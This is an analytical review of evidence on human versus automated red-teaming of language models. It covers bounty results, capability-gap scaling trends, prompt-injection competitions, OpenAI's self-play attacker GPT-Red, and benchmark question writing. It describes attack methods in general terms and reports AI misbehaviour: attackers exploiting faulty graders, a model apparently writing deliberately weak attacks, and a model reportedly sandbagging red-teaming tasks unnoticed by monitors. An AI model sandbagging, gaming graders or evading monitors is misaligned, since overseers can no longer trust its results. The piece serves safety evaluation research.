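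Bounties usually don't test how staff would respond to an attack. In the 2025 public test, Anthropic kept the classifiers fixed all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and update the classifiers when someone found a weakness. At the average pace of the latest round, an attacker would make about 3,400 attempts in thirty hours, giving the company many chances to notice. An attacker trying to avoid attention might need much longer than a bounty participant, or have to spread the work across many accounts.

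Extra layers can also introduce faults, like the deployment error in the first bounty. An expert who tests only the classifiers would miss such an error, so tests of the complete product are still necessary.

Hours also don't measure how useful the resulting answers are. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of the kind that had evaded earlier classifiers, Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker might spend 30 hours getting past the safeguards and end up with a much less competent assistant. Anthropic has since drafted a framework for rating jailbreaks by severity. Reporting such a rating alongside the hours would help distinguish attacks that give full access to a model's abilities from those that produce only garbled or partial help.

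## Predicting human success from the capability gap

Experts now need longer to break the best safeguards, and most attempts in open competitions fail. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how far people's success will fall. They had language models of differing ability stand in for human attackers against other language models, and related each attacker's success to the capability gap, the difference in general ability between attacker and target. They forecast that people will succeed less and less often as targets overtake them.

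The study first appeared in 2025 as *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*. The revision, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, replaced "laws" with "trends", which suits the evidence better.

### More than 600 pairs of models

The study covers over 600 attacker-target pairs with 29 targets, an average of about 20 attackers per target. Every attacker tried to get answers to the same set of harmful requests. The researchers first removed the attackers' own refusals, because a capable model that declined to write attacks would look like a weak attacker.

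The attacks imitated how human red-teamers work. The score was the best result over repeated tries, so it is closer to a scenario success rate than to the share of single attempts that succeed.

Researchers can vary the attacker's ability far more widely by using models than by recruiting people. A model can also attack 29 targets without getting tired or learning from the earlier ones. But the same attackers and targets recur across the 600 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations.

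Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics. Models with higher scores were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Scores on social-science questions predicted attack success better than scores on science and engineering questions did. The researchers concluded that developers should measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are.

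Persuasion is one natural explanation for the social-science result, since getting a model to drop a refusal resembles changing a person's mind. But a model that does well in psychology usually does well in physics too, so a modest difference between the two correlations is weak evidence of which knowledge an attacker uses.

### A straight line in log-odds

For each target, the researchers fitted a straight line:

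logit(*p*) = *k* × *g* + *b*, where *g* = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)

- *p* is the attacker's success rate against the target, from 0 to 1.
- *a* and *t* are the attacker's and the target's MMLU-Pro scores, also from 0 to 1.
- logit(*x*) is the log-odds of *x*, the natural logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). It is 0 when *x* is 50%, positive above that and negative below.
- *g* is the capability gap, which is positive when the attacker is more capable.
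- *k* is the slope, or how strongly success depends on the gap.
- *b* is the log-odds of success when attacker and target are equally capable.

Suppose a target scores 80% on MMLU-Pro and has *k* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5, values chosen for illustration. An attacker that scores 60% has a gap of 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98. Its log-odds of success are 1.5 × (−0.98) + 0.5 = −0.97, so it succeeds 27% of the time. An attacker that also scores 80% succeeds 62% of the time, and one that scores 90% succeeds 85% of the time.

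In the formula, attack success falls smoothly as the target model catches up with the attacker and then overtakes them, with no specific point at which attacks stop working. Whether success is high or low when the two are equally capable depends on *b*.

### The forecast for people

To apply the line to people, Panfilov and colleagues placed a human attacker at 0.898 on MMLU-Pro and kept that score fixed while the targets improved. With the same illustrative *k* and *b*, the prediction looks like this:

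| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Predicted human success |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +1.77 | 96% |
| 80% | +0.79 | 84% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 62% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 34% |
| 98% | −1.72 | 11% |

The top MMLU-Pro score listed by the testing firm Artificial Analysis is 89.8%, from Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which equals the human level used in this forecast. Forecasts for stronger models will therefore depend on scores near the top of the scale, where MMLU-Pro is least informative. Going from 95% to 98% widens the capability gap as much as going from 80% to 91%, but a few wrong answer keys could hide or create a three-point difference.

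The human score is also unreliable. The 0.898 figure probably comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the older and easier test MMLU and estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%. That estimate combines 95th-percentile human scores on the exams behind each subject with educated guesses where no such data existed. It assumes a different expert for each subject, but no single attacker is an expert in all of them. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5% on the same test, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

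If a skilled red-teamer would really score 70% on MMLU-Pro, the illustrative line gives a 42% success rate against the target that scores 80%, compared with 84% under the forecast's assumption.

### Does a knowledge test measure attack skill?

The capability gap may predict attack success fairly well when the attackers are language models. Larger models with better training tend to improve at most things together, so almost any broad test will roughly rank them as attackers. People's skills are less closely linked. Someone can be brilliant at manipulating chatbots and know no chemistry, and an early leader in Gray Swan's Arena was a lawyer. A correlation across models is therefore weak grounds for predicting how well a person will do.

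Even among models, attack skill depends on more than general ability. With the same number of queries to the target, OpenAI's GPT-Red, which was trained to attack, succeeds more often than the general model GPT-5.5.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that skill in other areas of cybersecurity predicts success at prompt injection. At Google DeepMind, they compared five attacker models using ExploitBench, which tests how well models find and exploit software flaws. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest (87.4%) and was also the best attacker. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were about equally good attackers, even though they scored 54.4% and 32.2%.

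Against Gemini 3.6 Flash, the five attackers succeeded in 83% to 97% of scenarios. A rough straight-line fit of the log-odds of success against the log-odds of the attacker's ExploitBench score has a slope of about 0.5. The fit predicts 92% for GLM-5.3, which succeeded in 89%, and 97% for Argon, which matches its observed rate. Without Argon, the slope falls to about 0.35, and the remaining four attackers are too few to establish a trend.

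*LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) complicates the claim that stronger models attack better. It had models try to talk other models out of their refusals in five-turn conversations. Weak attackers had almost no success, and larger Qwen models were not reliably better than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training for attacks, overcame refusals on creationism, flat-earth claims, climate denial and opposition to vaccines, but failed on Holocaust denial and claims about race and IQ. A much stronger attacker therefore did help, but only on topics where the refusal was weak enough.

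The other experiment, in *Playing Along* (2026), used a game in which the defender tries to mislead its attacker. A small Qwen model fooled Gemini 3 Flash 36% of the time and the stronger GPT-5.4 51% of the time. Spotting a bluff is a different skill from getting past a refusal, so this is limited evidence against the trend.

### People learn, and they use tools

The forecast assumes the human score stays constant. This is reasonable for an unaided person's knowledge but less so for attack skill, because both the UK institute's experts and the competition participants built on their earlier attacks.

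People who lack the skill to write an attack can also copy one that worked on another model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks with its own experiments, tested attacks written against one model on others. Several kinds succeeded more often on the new target than on the original, probably when the original was more capable or better trained for safety.

Crowdworkers' gains from a writing assistant suggest that tools matter even more. If people can use an attacker model about as capable as the target, the gap stays near zero however capable the target becomes. The formula then predicts no decline in success as the target improves, because success depends only on *b*.

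The forecast is therefore best read as applying to people working alone. It is still useful because many red-teaming projects have relied on such people, but it does not mean that future systems will be safe from human attackers.

### Would people's results follow the models' line?

The attacker models imitate human methods but get only a limited number of tries per request. Experts can search for much longer, so one of them could eventually find a universal jailbreak even when the predicted success rate is low.

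Imitation also covers only methods that people have already invented. When a model applies a known technique badly, we learn little about a person who would drop the technique and think of another. Researchers could test directly whether people's success rates fall on the line by giving people of varied ability an MMLU-Pro sample and the same harmful requests. The 2026 experiments above varied the attacker by switching between models, so they did not test this.

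Some targets, notably some early Llama models, did not fit the line even when the attackers were models. Unusually strict safety training may be the reason. If a target refuses nearly every request, weak and strong attackers all score close to zero, and the small differences between them are mostly noise, so a slope fitted to those scores means little. The same happened on Holocaust denial in the persuasion experiment, where more capable attackers did no better.

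These exceptions are a problem for prediction because careful developers are likely to give future models strict safety training. For such models, *k* may be close to zero over the relevant range of attackers, and a line fitted to more permissive models would give misleading predictions.

### Is it capability or safety training?

A line fitted to one target cannot show that the *target's* capability matters. The target's score is the same for all its attackers, so the formula can be rewritten as

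logit(*p*) = *k* × logit(*a*) + [*b* − *k* × logit(*t*)]

The part in brackets is a single constant for each target. Any other value of *t* would fit the data equally well with a different *b*, so the fitted slopes show only that more capable attackers do better. Showing that more capable targets resist better requires comparing targets, which also differ in how much safety training they had.

The forecast for people needs this second kind of evidence because it holds the attacker fixed and changes the target. It also depends on assumed values of *k* and *b* for models that don't exist yet. If safety training lowered *b* in the earlier example from 0.5 to −2, human success at a gap of zero would fall from 62% to 12%, about the same drop as if the target's MMLU-Pro score rose from 89.8% to 98%.

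Kurakin and colleagues provide the most useful recent comparison. They tested prompt injection in 100 simulated scenarios in which the attacker tried to get the model to take a harmless but unrelated action, such as logging a patient's vital signs during a request to book a tutor. Because the action was harmless, the test measured whether a model resists injected instructions, not whether it recognizes dangerous actions. They also switched off the filters around the Gemini models. The table shows the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 150 tries.

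| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

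Argon was the best attacker against every target, as Panfilov and colleagues would predict. The three Flash models differed little from one another.

In four cells of the table, a model attacks itself, so the capability gap is zero by any measure. A formula with the same *b* for every target would predict the same success rate in all four, but the actual rates are 83%, 18%, 27% and 13%. In log-odds, *b* falls from about +1.6 for Gemini 3.6 Flash to −1.9 for Argon. Something other than the gap must differ between these models. Training against prompt injection is the obvious candidate, though the experiment does not isolate its effect.

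The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3.8 Flash on ExploitBench, but Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 93% of scenarios when attacking GLM-5.3 and only 27% when attacking a copy of itself. Kurakin and colleagues note that all three open-weight models resisted attacks poorly despite doing well on ordinary capability tests.

Size alone does not protect a model from other kinds of attack either. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), an automated multi-turn attack succeeded on 96–100% of harmful requests against six of ten recent models, some of them very large. The same method had a 97% success rate against GPT-4. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that one kind of attack on reward models, which score other models' answers, worked more often as the reward models grew from 1 to 8 billion parameters.

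Newer models can also be more vulnerable to persuasion than older ones. A single persuasive message succeeded in 0.42% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% against the later Fable 5.1, according to *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026).

### Capability may make safety training work better

The two explanations can both be true. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2024) reports attacks on classifiers ranging from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, using automated searches for text that changes the answer. Without safety training, the effect of size depended on the task. When the classifiers judged film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest and less than 20% of the time against the largest. When they detected spam, making the model more than 50 times larger raised the success rate over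 part of the size range.

The researchers then trained the classifiers on successful attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of resistance, and they often generalised better to a new kind of attack. In a separate test of chat models that already had safety training, larger ones resisted harmful requests better, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the same effect.

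This would explain why, among Anthropic's 2022 assistants, larger size appeared to help only those trained with human feedback. On this account, greater capability lowers human success mostly by making safety training more effective, so a developer who skips that training gets little of the benefit.

Howe and colleagues found that, at the model sizes they studied, doubling the computing power used for both attack and adversarial training left the attacker better off. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew and might eventually disappear, but that is an extrapolation from small classifiers.

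### Why competitions found only a weak link

The 2025 injection arena and the UK institute's analysis both found correlations of about 0.3 between a target's capability and its resistance. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports that newer models were little more robust than older ones. *AgentPerturb* (2026) disrupted the interactions of agents built on ten models, without deliberately attacking them, and found a positive but non-significant link between capability and robustness. Two DeepSeek models had almost identical capability scores, but on one benchmark the drop in performance was more than ten times as large for one as for the other.

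These findings are compatible with a steep line for each target, because attack success can depend heavily on who attacks and only weakly on how capable the target is. The strongest evidence in the model study comes from changing the attacker, while in a competition broadly similar crowds attack different targets.

Most models in competitions are also recent and fairly similar in ability, while the 29 targets in the model study were more varied. A real effect of capability is harder to see in a narrow range, especially when developers differ so much in how they train for safety.

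Capability and safety training have tended to increase together at the leading companies over several years, so a forecast based on capability could correctly predict the decline in human success even if capability isn't the cause. Kurakin and colleagues say that human red-teaming in Gray Swan's arena is close to saturation, with recent Gemini models and some Claude models failing on less than 1% of attacks. This is consistent with the forecast, but people wrote those attacks against earlier models.

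A highly capable model with little safety training should be hard for unaided people to attack if the capability gap is what matters, but easy if safety training matters more. The results for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek make the second explanation look more likely.

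## People and automated attackers on the same targets

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues found that people who attacked over several turns of conversation succeeded more often than automated attackers. Two later comparisons had opposite results. In the first, from October 2025, people and a search program attempted the same 29 scenarios. People as a group succeeded in all of them, and the program succeeded in 69%. In the second, from July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models, succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

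Automated attackers did improve between the two comparisons, but much of the reversal probably comes from how each one counted people's successes.

### Twenty-nine shared scenarios

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, often against a fixed list of known attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

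Both people and a program acted as attackers in many of the prompt-injection tests. Each scenario combined a user's request, a harmful action for the attacker to cause, an underlying model and usually a defence. The requests came from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent uses tools such as a calendar or a workplace chat.

More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote text for the agent to read, watched its reasoning and actions, and learned at once whether the attack had worked. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

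The program was an evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of past attempts and tries to improve on them. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro received some of these attempts, with their scores and the target's responses, and wrote eight new versions. The program tried them on the target, another model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the promising versions were added to the pool. When the defence was a separate filter, the program also received the filter's confidence score, which the human attackers did not see. The program could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

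In every scenario, at least one person succeeded. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the program, which did better than the other two people. A lead of two scenarios could easily be chance, especially for the best of three people, so the program was roughly as good as a committed individual. The comparison is imprecise because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

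### A crowd against a single run

A crowd can succeed in nearly every scenario even if most of its members fail. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of succeeding in a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.5%. Up to about 500 people tried each scenario in the competition.

The program ran only once per scenario, although Nasr and colleagues found that its results varied a lot between runs. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success in every scenario, the program would succeed in about 90% of scenarios with two runs and 97% with three. The real gain would be smaller because scenarios differ in difficulty. Extra runs would still probably help more than extra queries within a run, since most searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries.

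Nasr and colleagues also conclude that people needed fewer queries than the program, and that the best participant used as few as 50. But they counted each person's queries separately. If 200 people make 50 queries each, the group makes 10,000 in total, compared with the program's 800. Counted this way, the program may have been more efficient.

Most submissions by people failed. Nasr and colleagues report the success rate of these submissions for 30 combinations of a model and a defence. The rate was below 13% for 25 of them, and never above 1.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Three combinations have a rate of 0.0%, although the researchers say that people defeated every challenge. The rates may be rounded, or they may cover only attacks after which the agent also completed the user's request.

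The competition's scoring rule required the agent to complete that request, but the comparison with the program did not. People may therefore have aimed for something harder than the comparison required. They also lost points for longer attacks and could win $200 for the shortest successful one in each challenge. The program's attacks were not judged on length, so it might have done worse under the competition's rules.

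### Training an attacker through self-play

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more reward. The training used self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of defending models learn at the same time. As OpenAI describes it, one round works as follows:

1. The training software selects a task, a defending model, a harmful goal and a place where the attacker may insert text.
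2. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender, revises them and submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The defender encounters the submitted attack partway through its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the original task.
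5. The software updates both models to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

The defender's reward has to depend on how well it does the original task as well as how well it resists attacks. Otherwise, it could learn to resist attacks by refusing to do anything.

This loop resembles dynamic adversarial data collection, except that a program writes the attacks. When the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red's success rate dips until GPT-Red finds another. Crowdworkers who attacked retrained models also had to look for new tricks, but they could not practise at anything near GPT-Red's scale. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it had used for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model.

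Early versions with a single defender tended to settle on a narrow set of attacks, so OpenAI added more defenders with different weaknesses. In one experiment with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender. OpenAI also tried training only the attacker. That attacker was better against the defender it had practised on but worse against unfamiliar ones.

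### What the 84% and 13% measure

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a replica of the 2025 injection arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, but GPT-Red had trained against earlier OpenAI models, which may have included GPT-5.1.

The resources available to the human attackers and GPT-Red are hard to compare. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.1 and revise its attack before submitting it, but OpenAI does not say how many queries it could make. During training, GPT-Red sometimes had access to everything the target did in response to an attack, and often to the probability the target assigned to each piece of text. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-Red had the same feedback in the arena test.

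People in the original arena could also revise their attacks, but they did not see probabilities. The competition included GPT-5.1 only in its second main wave, so people made fewer attempts against that model than against the others.

It is also unclear what the 13% measures. OpenAI describes it as the percentage of scenarios in which people succeeded, but it cannot be the percentage in which at least one person did. The collection of successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues released to testers includes 109 against GPT-5.1, with at most nine per scenario, so people succeeded in at least 13 scenarios. The two main waves had 37 scenarios between them, so at least one person succeeded in at least 35% of scenarios, and the percentage is higher if the second wave covered only some of the 37.

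Another possible explanation, based on OpenAI's paper, is that the human figure is the average success rate of individual attacks that people had already written. The paper describes a dataset of arena scenarios with human-written attacks, which the researchers replaced with new attacks by GPT-5.5 or GPT-Red, and it reports average success rates. If OpenAI used the full collection of 2,679 attacks, only 4% came from people's successes against GPT-5.1, and people had written the rest against other models.

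When GPT-5.5 had to write one attack without any access to GPT-5.1, its average success rate was about the same as people's. An experienced attacker who could keep revising an attack would probably do better than that, so 13% is a poor estimate of what skilled people can achieve. OpenAI cautions that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people at every kind of red teaming.

The replica may also have used different rules. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-Red's attacks had to stay hidden from the user, as most had to in the original arena. Without that requirement, GPT-Red's task would have been much easier than the one people faced.

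### Why the comparisons point in opposite directions

| | 29 shared scenarios, 2025 | Arena replica, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker | A search program using a general-purpose model | A model trained to attack |
| Targets | Several models, most with an added defence | GPT-5.1 |
| Program's budget | One run of up to 800 queries per scenario | Not stated |
| People's budget | Varied by person and scenario | Varied, with fewer attempts on GPT-5.1 than on other models |
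| When people counted as successful | When anyone succeeded | Apparently an average over individual attacks |
| People's success rate | 100% | 13% |
| Program's success rate | 69% | 84% |

Most of the difference in people's results could come from how the two studies counted successes. People would have looked much weaker than the program if Nasr and colleagues had averaged over individual submissions. Pooling all the attacks on GPT-5.1 would have raised people's 13% in OpenAI's study to at least 35%, though we can't tell how close it would have come to GPT-Red's 84%.

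The automated attackers also differed in ability. OpenAI gave GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 the same ten tasks, in which they tried to get a coding agent to leak data. They made similar progress on the easier tasks. GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept succeeding on harder ones, so training seems to help most against difficult targets.

The 2025 search program also did worse against difficult targets. In a larger test without added defences, it succeeded in every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, but in only 75% of them against GPT-5 Mini. A trained attacker might well have succeeded in some of the scenarios it missed.

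Access to the target also matters. In another of OpenAI's experiments, an attacker that could revise its attack after each response succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts. Without any attack training, GPT-5.5 also succeeded substantially more often in the arena replica when it could query GPT-5.1.

GPT-Red's familiarity with OpenAI's models may be another advantage. OpenAI does not report how GPT-Red performs against Claude or Gemini, so the 84% may overstate its ability against other developers' models.

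The evidence suggests that a trained automated attacker with access to the target now beats a typical human competitor on well-defined tasks. It does not show whether GPT-Red would beat a large crowd or the best individuals. A fairer test would give people and the program the same feedback and the same total number of attempts, then count a scenario as a success for either side if any of that side's attempts worked. The results would also need to include the hours and computing costs, because an attempt takes a person much longer than a program.

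### Does resistance to GPT-Red carry over to other attackers?

OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.05% of attempts. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model in the chat and tries to override instructions with higher authority, such as the developer's. The arena tested indirect injections instead.

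The 0.05% figure comes from environments that OpenAI kept out of training, but the attacker was the same one that produced the training data. Other tests of GPT-5.6 had different results.

| Test | Share of attacks on which GPT-5.6 failed |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the arena replica | Below 4% |
| GPT-Red's strongest indirect attacks, and kinds of task excluded from training | Between 11% and 50%, depending on the test |
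| People's attacks from the 2025 arena | 0%, after correcting one grading error |

The test in the third row is deliberately hard. For part of it, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Some failures may also be grading errors. Still, these rates are hundreds of times higher than 0.05%, so resistance depends on how closely an attack resembles those used in training. Even these tests do not involve an attacker from outside OpenAI.

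None of the human attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks, because people wrote them in 2025 against older models and could not revise them after seeing GPT-5.6's responses. Nasr and colleagues show that this kind of test can mislead. One model that its developers had trained to resist injections failed on 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but on 96% once the search program could adapt its attacks. GPT-5 Mini, without any added defence, resisted every attack in the fixed set, yet the search program succeeded 75% of the time.

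The result below 4% is more informative because GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6. OpenAI also ran this test without the extra safeguards used in its products, so the complete system may be more robust. But GPT-Red's attacks still followed patterns from its training, and GPT-5.6 had been trained on attacks with those patterns. A person or another developer's model might search for attacks quite differently.

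Earlier research on image classifiers gives some reason for optimism. Nasr and colleagues note that training against fixed attacks failed, while training against attacks that were continually optimised during training produced real resistance. But that resistance applied only to the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI's method is closer to the successful approach than to training on a fixed list, but the same limit probably applies.

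GPT-Red also had less training on attacks that use images, take several turns or are meant to get forbidden help from a chatbot, so the 0.05% is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.6 resists them. Attacks over several turns seem especially worth testing with people, who beat automated attackers at them in 2024.

### Finding new kinds of attack

People limit GPT-Red's search by choosing its goals, the tasks it may interfere with and where it may insert text. An attacker outside the company could ignore these limits. OpenAI is cautious about the arena result for a similar reason, noting that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not explore.

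Automated attackers can find new techniques within those limits. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a class of direct injections that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. These injections succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

People may have found the same idea first, though. Dziemian and colleagues' catalogue of attacks from the 2025 arena includes a technique of the same name. Participants used it in almost 14,000 attempts, and it had the highest success rate of any technique listed. OpenAI says that its discovery was independent, which is plausible. But independently finding a technique that people already use doesn't show that an automated attacker can replace them as a source of new ideas.

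People can also direct the automated search. OpenAI found that GPT-Red responds well to examples and general guidance about which strategies to try. Similarly, FAR.AI found that expert guidance produced many more universal jailbreaks than a random search. A specialist might therefore be more useful suggesting new directions to a program than writing every attack by hand.

### Choosing which harms to look for

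A program can make millions of attempts and never test for a harm that nobody included in its goals. Human red teams can also miss such harms. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, including engineers, product managers and researchers. They found that subtle harms to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after a product's release. They blame this partly on organisations that resist change and on testing that pays too little attention to users.

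The red teamers may also differ from many of the users. Only two of the 17 were women, the average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. The sample is small and from one country, but it shows why hiring people to attack a model does not guarantee a good choice of harms to test. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development and more research with users. Both could also help developers set better goals for automated attackers.

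### Checking what the program reports

An automated attacker is optimised to raise its score, which may not match what the researchers want. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker had raised its score by exploiting a known quirk of language models, which showed nothing useful about the defence. They checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none depended on weaknesses in the scoring. In the competition, human judges also decided appeals when the automatic scoring failed.

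Some of OpenAI's attackers also exploited ambiguities in the instructions or grading code. Counting these exploits as real failures would inflate the attack success rate. Training on them could teach the target to satisfy a faulty grader, much as wrong labels spoiled some of the data in the early crowdworker projects.

Errors can also make the target look safer than it is. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) studied attackers that diagnose a failed attempt and then write a new one. They used the same underlying model as target and attacker but varied which session did each job. The target's own session was good at explaining why an attack had failed. Attacks written by a separate session succeeded 63.2% of the time when the target's session had made the diagnosis, and 57.3% when a separate session had made it.

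When the target's session had to write the next attack itself, the success rate fell to 46.2%. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%, which explains much of the fall. But in one set-up with GPT-5.1, only 3.6% of tasks had a refusal, and the success rate on direct requests for harmful actions still dropped from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with the model writing deliberately weak attacks, though they do not claim to know its motive.

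A stronger general model may be a worse attacker if it holds back. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks such as red teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. If developers use such a model to attack its successor, a low attack success rate could mean that the attacker held back.

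This is a good reason to distrust unchecked automated results. Nasr and colleagues, whose team includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, conclude that automated methods cannot yet reliably expose every vulnerability. They want companies to keep using human attackers and to tell those attackers which defences are in place. OpenAI also plans to continue human and outside red teaming alongside GPT-Red.

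One easy check would be to plant known weaknesses in a test system and see how many the automated attacker finds. If it misses weaknesses that a person can easily exploit, its failure to break the real target is little evidence that the target is secure.

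## Experts writing exam questions that frontier models fail

Besides using automated attackers, test organisers have responded to falling hit rates by asking specialists to write questions that models fail because the answer takes rare knowledge or a long chain of reasoning. The early crowdworkers wrote about short, ordinary texts that most people could understand, so when a model failed, the cause was usually a trick of wording or reasoning.

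The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in early 2025. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of the Palmyrene text on a Roman tombstone.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed questions, according to Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and the rest covers subjects from chemistry to classics. A question went through these steps:

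1. The writer submitted an original question with a short answer and a detailed solution.
2. Software put the question to a group of leading models. Questions with an image went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. Every model had to fail, except that one could get a multiple-choice question right, in case it had guessed.
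3. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field suggested improvements.
4. The organisers and expert reviewers chose the final questions.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts against the models | More than 70,000 | |
| Questions sent to expert review | About 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after review | About 6,000 | 46% |
| First public release | 3,000 | 50% |
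| Current public set | 2,500 | 83% |

The figure of 3,000 comes from Scale AI. The organisers also kept a private set of questions, so they accepted more than 50% of the candidates. After the release, they offered rewards for finding errors and removed questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web. The current public set contains about 3.6% of the original attempts.

Only the first of these percentages concerns fooling models, and it is not comparable with the hit rates in earlier cases. An attempt counted only if every model failed. With six models, a 19% success rate could mean that each model failed on 76% of attempts, if they failed independently, or on only 19%, if they always failed together. The organisers also encouraged writers to change a question when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, so the 70,000 attempts probably include many versions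 of the same question. Attempts were also counted before anyone else had confirmed the writer's answer.

The later percentages depend on the judgement of reviewers and organisers, so a change in any of them would reflect their standards more than the models' abilities.

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That is $200 per question in the current set, compared with about $1.00 for a validated *Adversarial NLI* example. Most accepted questions won nothing, but their writers could become co-authors of the paper. Paying for the best questions gives writers less reason to submit doubtful ones than paying for every model failure would, if reviewers can tell which questions are good.

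### How mistakes got through

Like crowdworkers' mislabelled examples, a question with a wrong reference answer almost always gets past the models. If only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong reference answers and all of these passed, they would make up about 2,100 of the 13,000 questions sent to review, or 16%. Crowdworkers could check one another's labels in a minute, but the exam's organisers did not expect reviewers to verify full solutions because many questions were too specialised.

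FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientific research, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam with a literature-search agent and outside experts. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

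The organisers' own estimates are lower than FutureHouse's. Before the release, they had students from leading US universities fully solve two samples of 200 questions, and they revised the exam after each round. Auditors, organisers and question writers discussed each suspected error until they agreed. Phan and colleagues put the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%, which they consider similar to the rates for other well-known benchmarks. In response to FutureHouse, they also had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. Counting every question to which even one reviewer objected raised this to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure.

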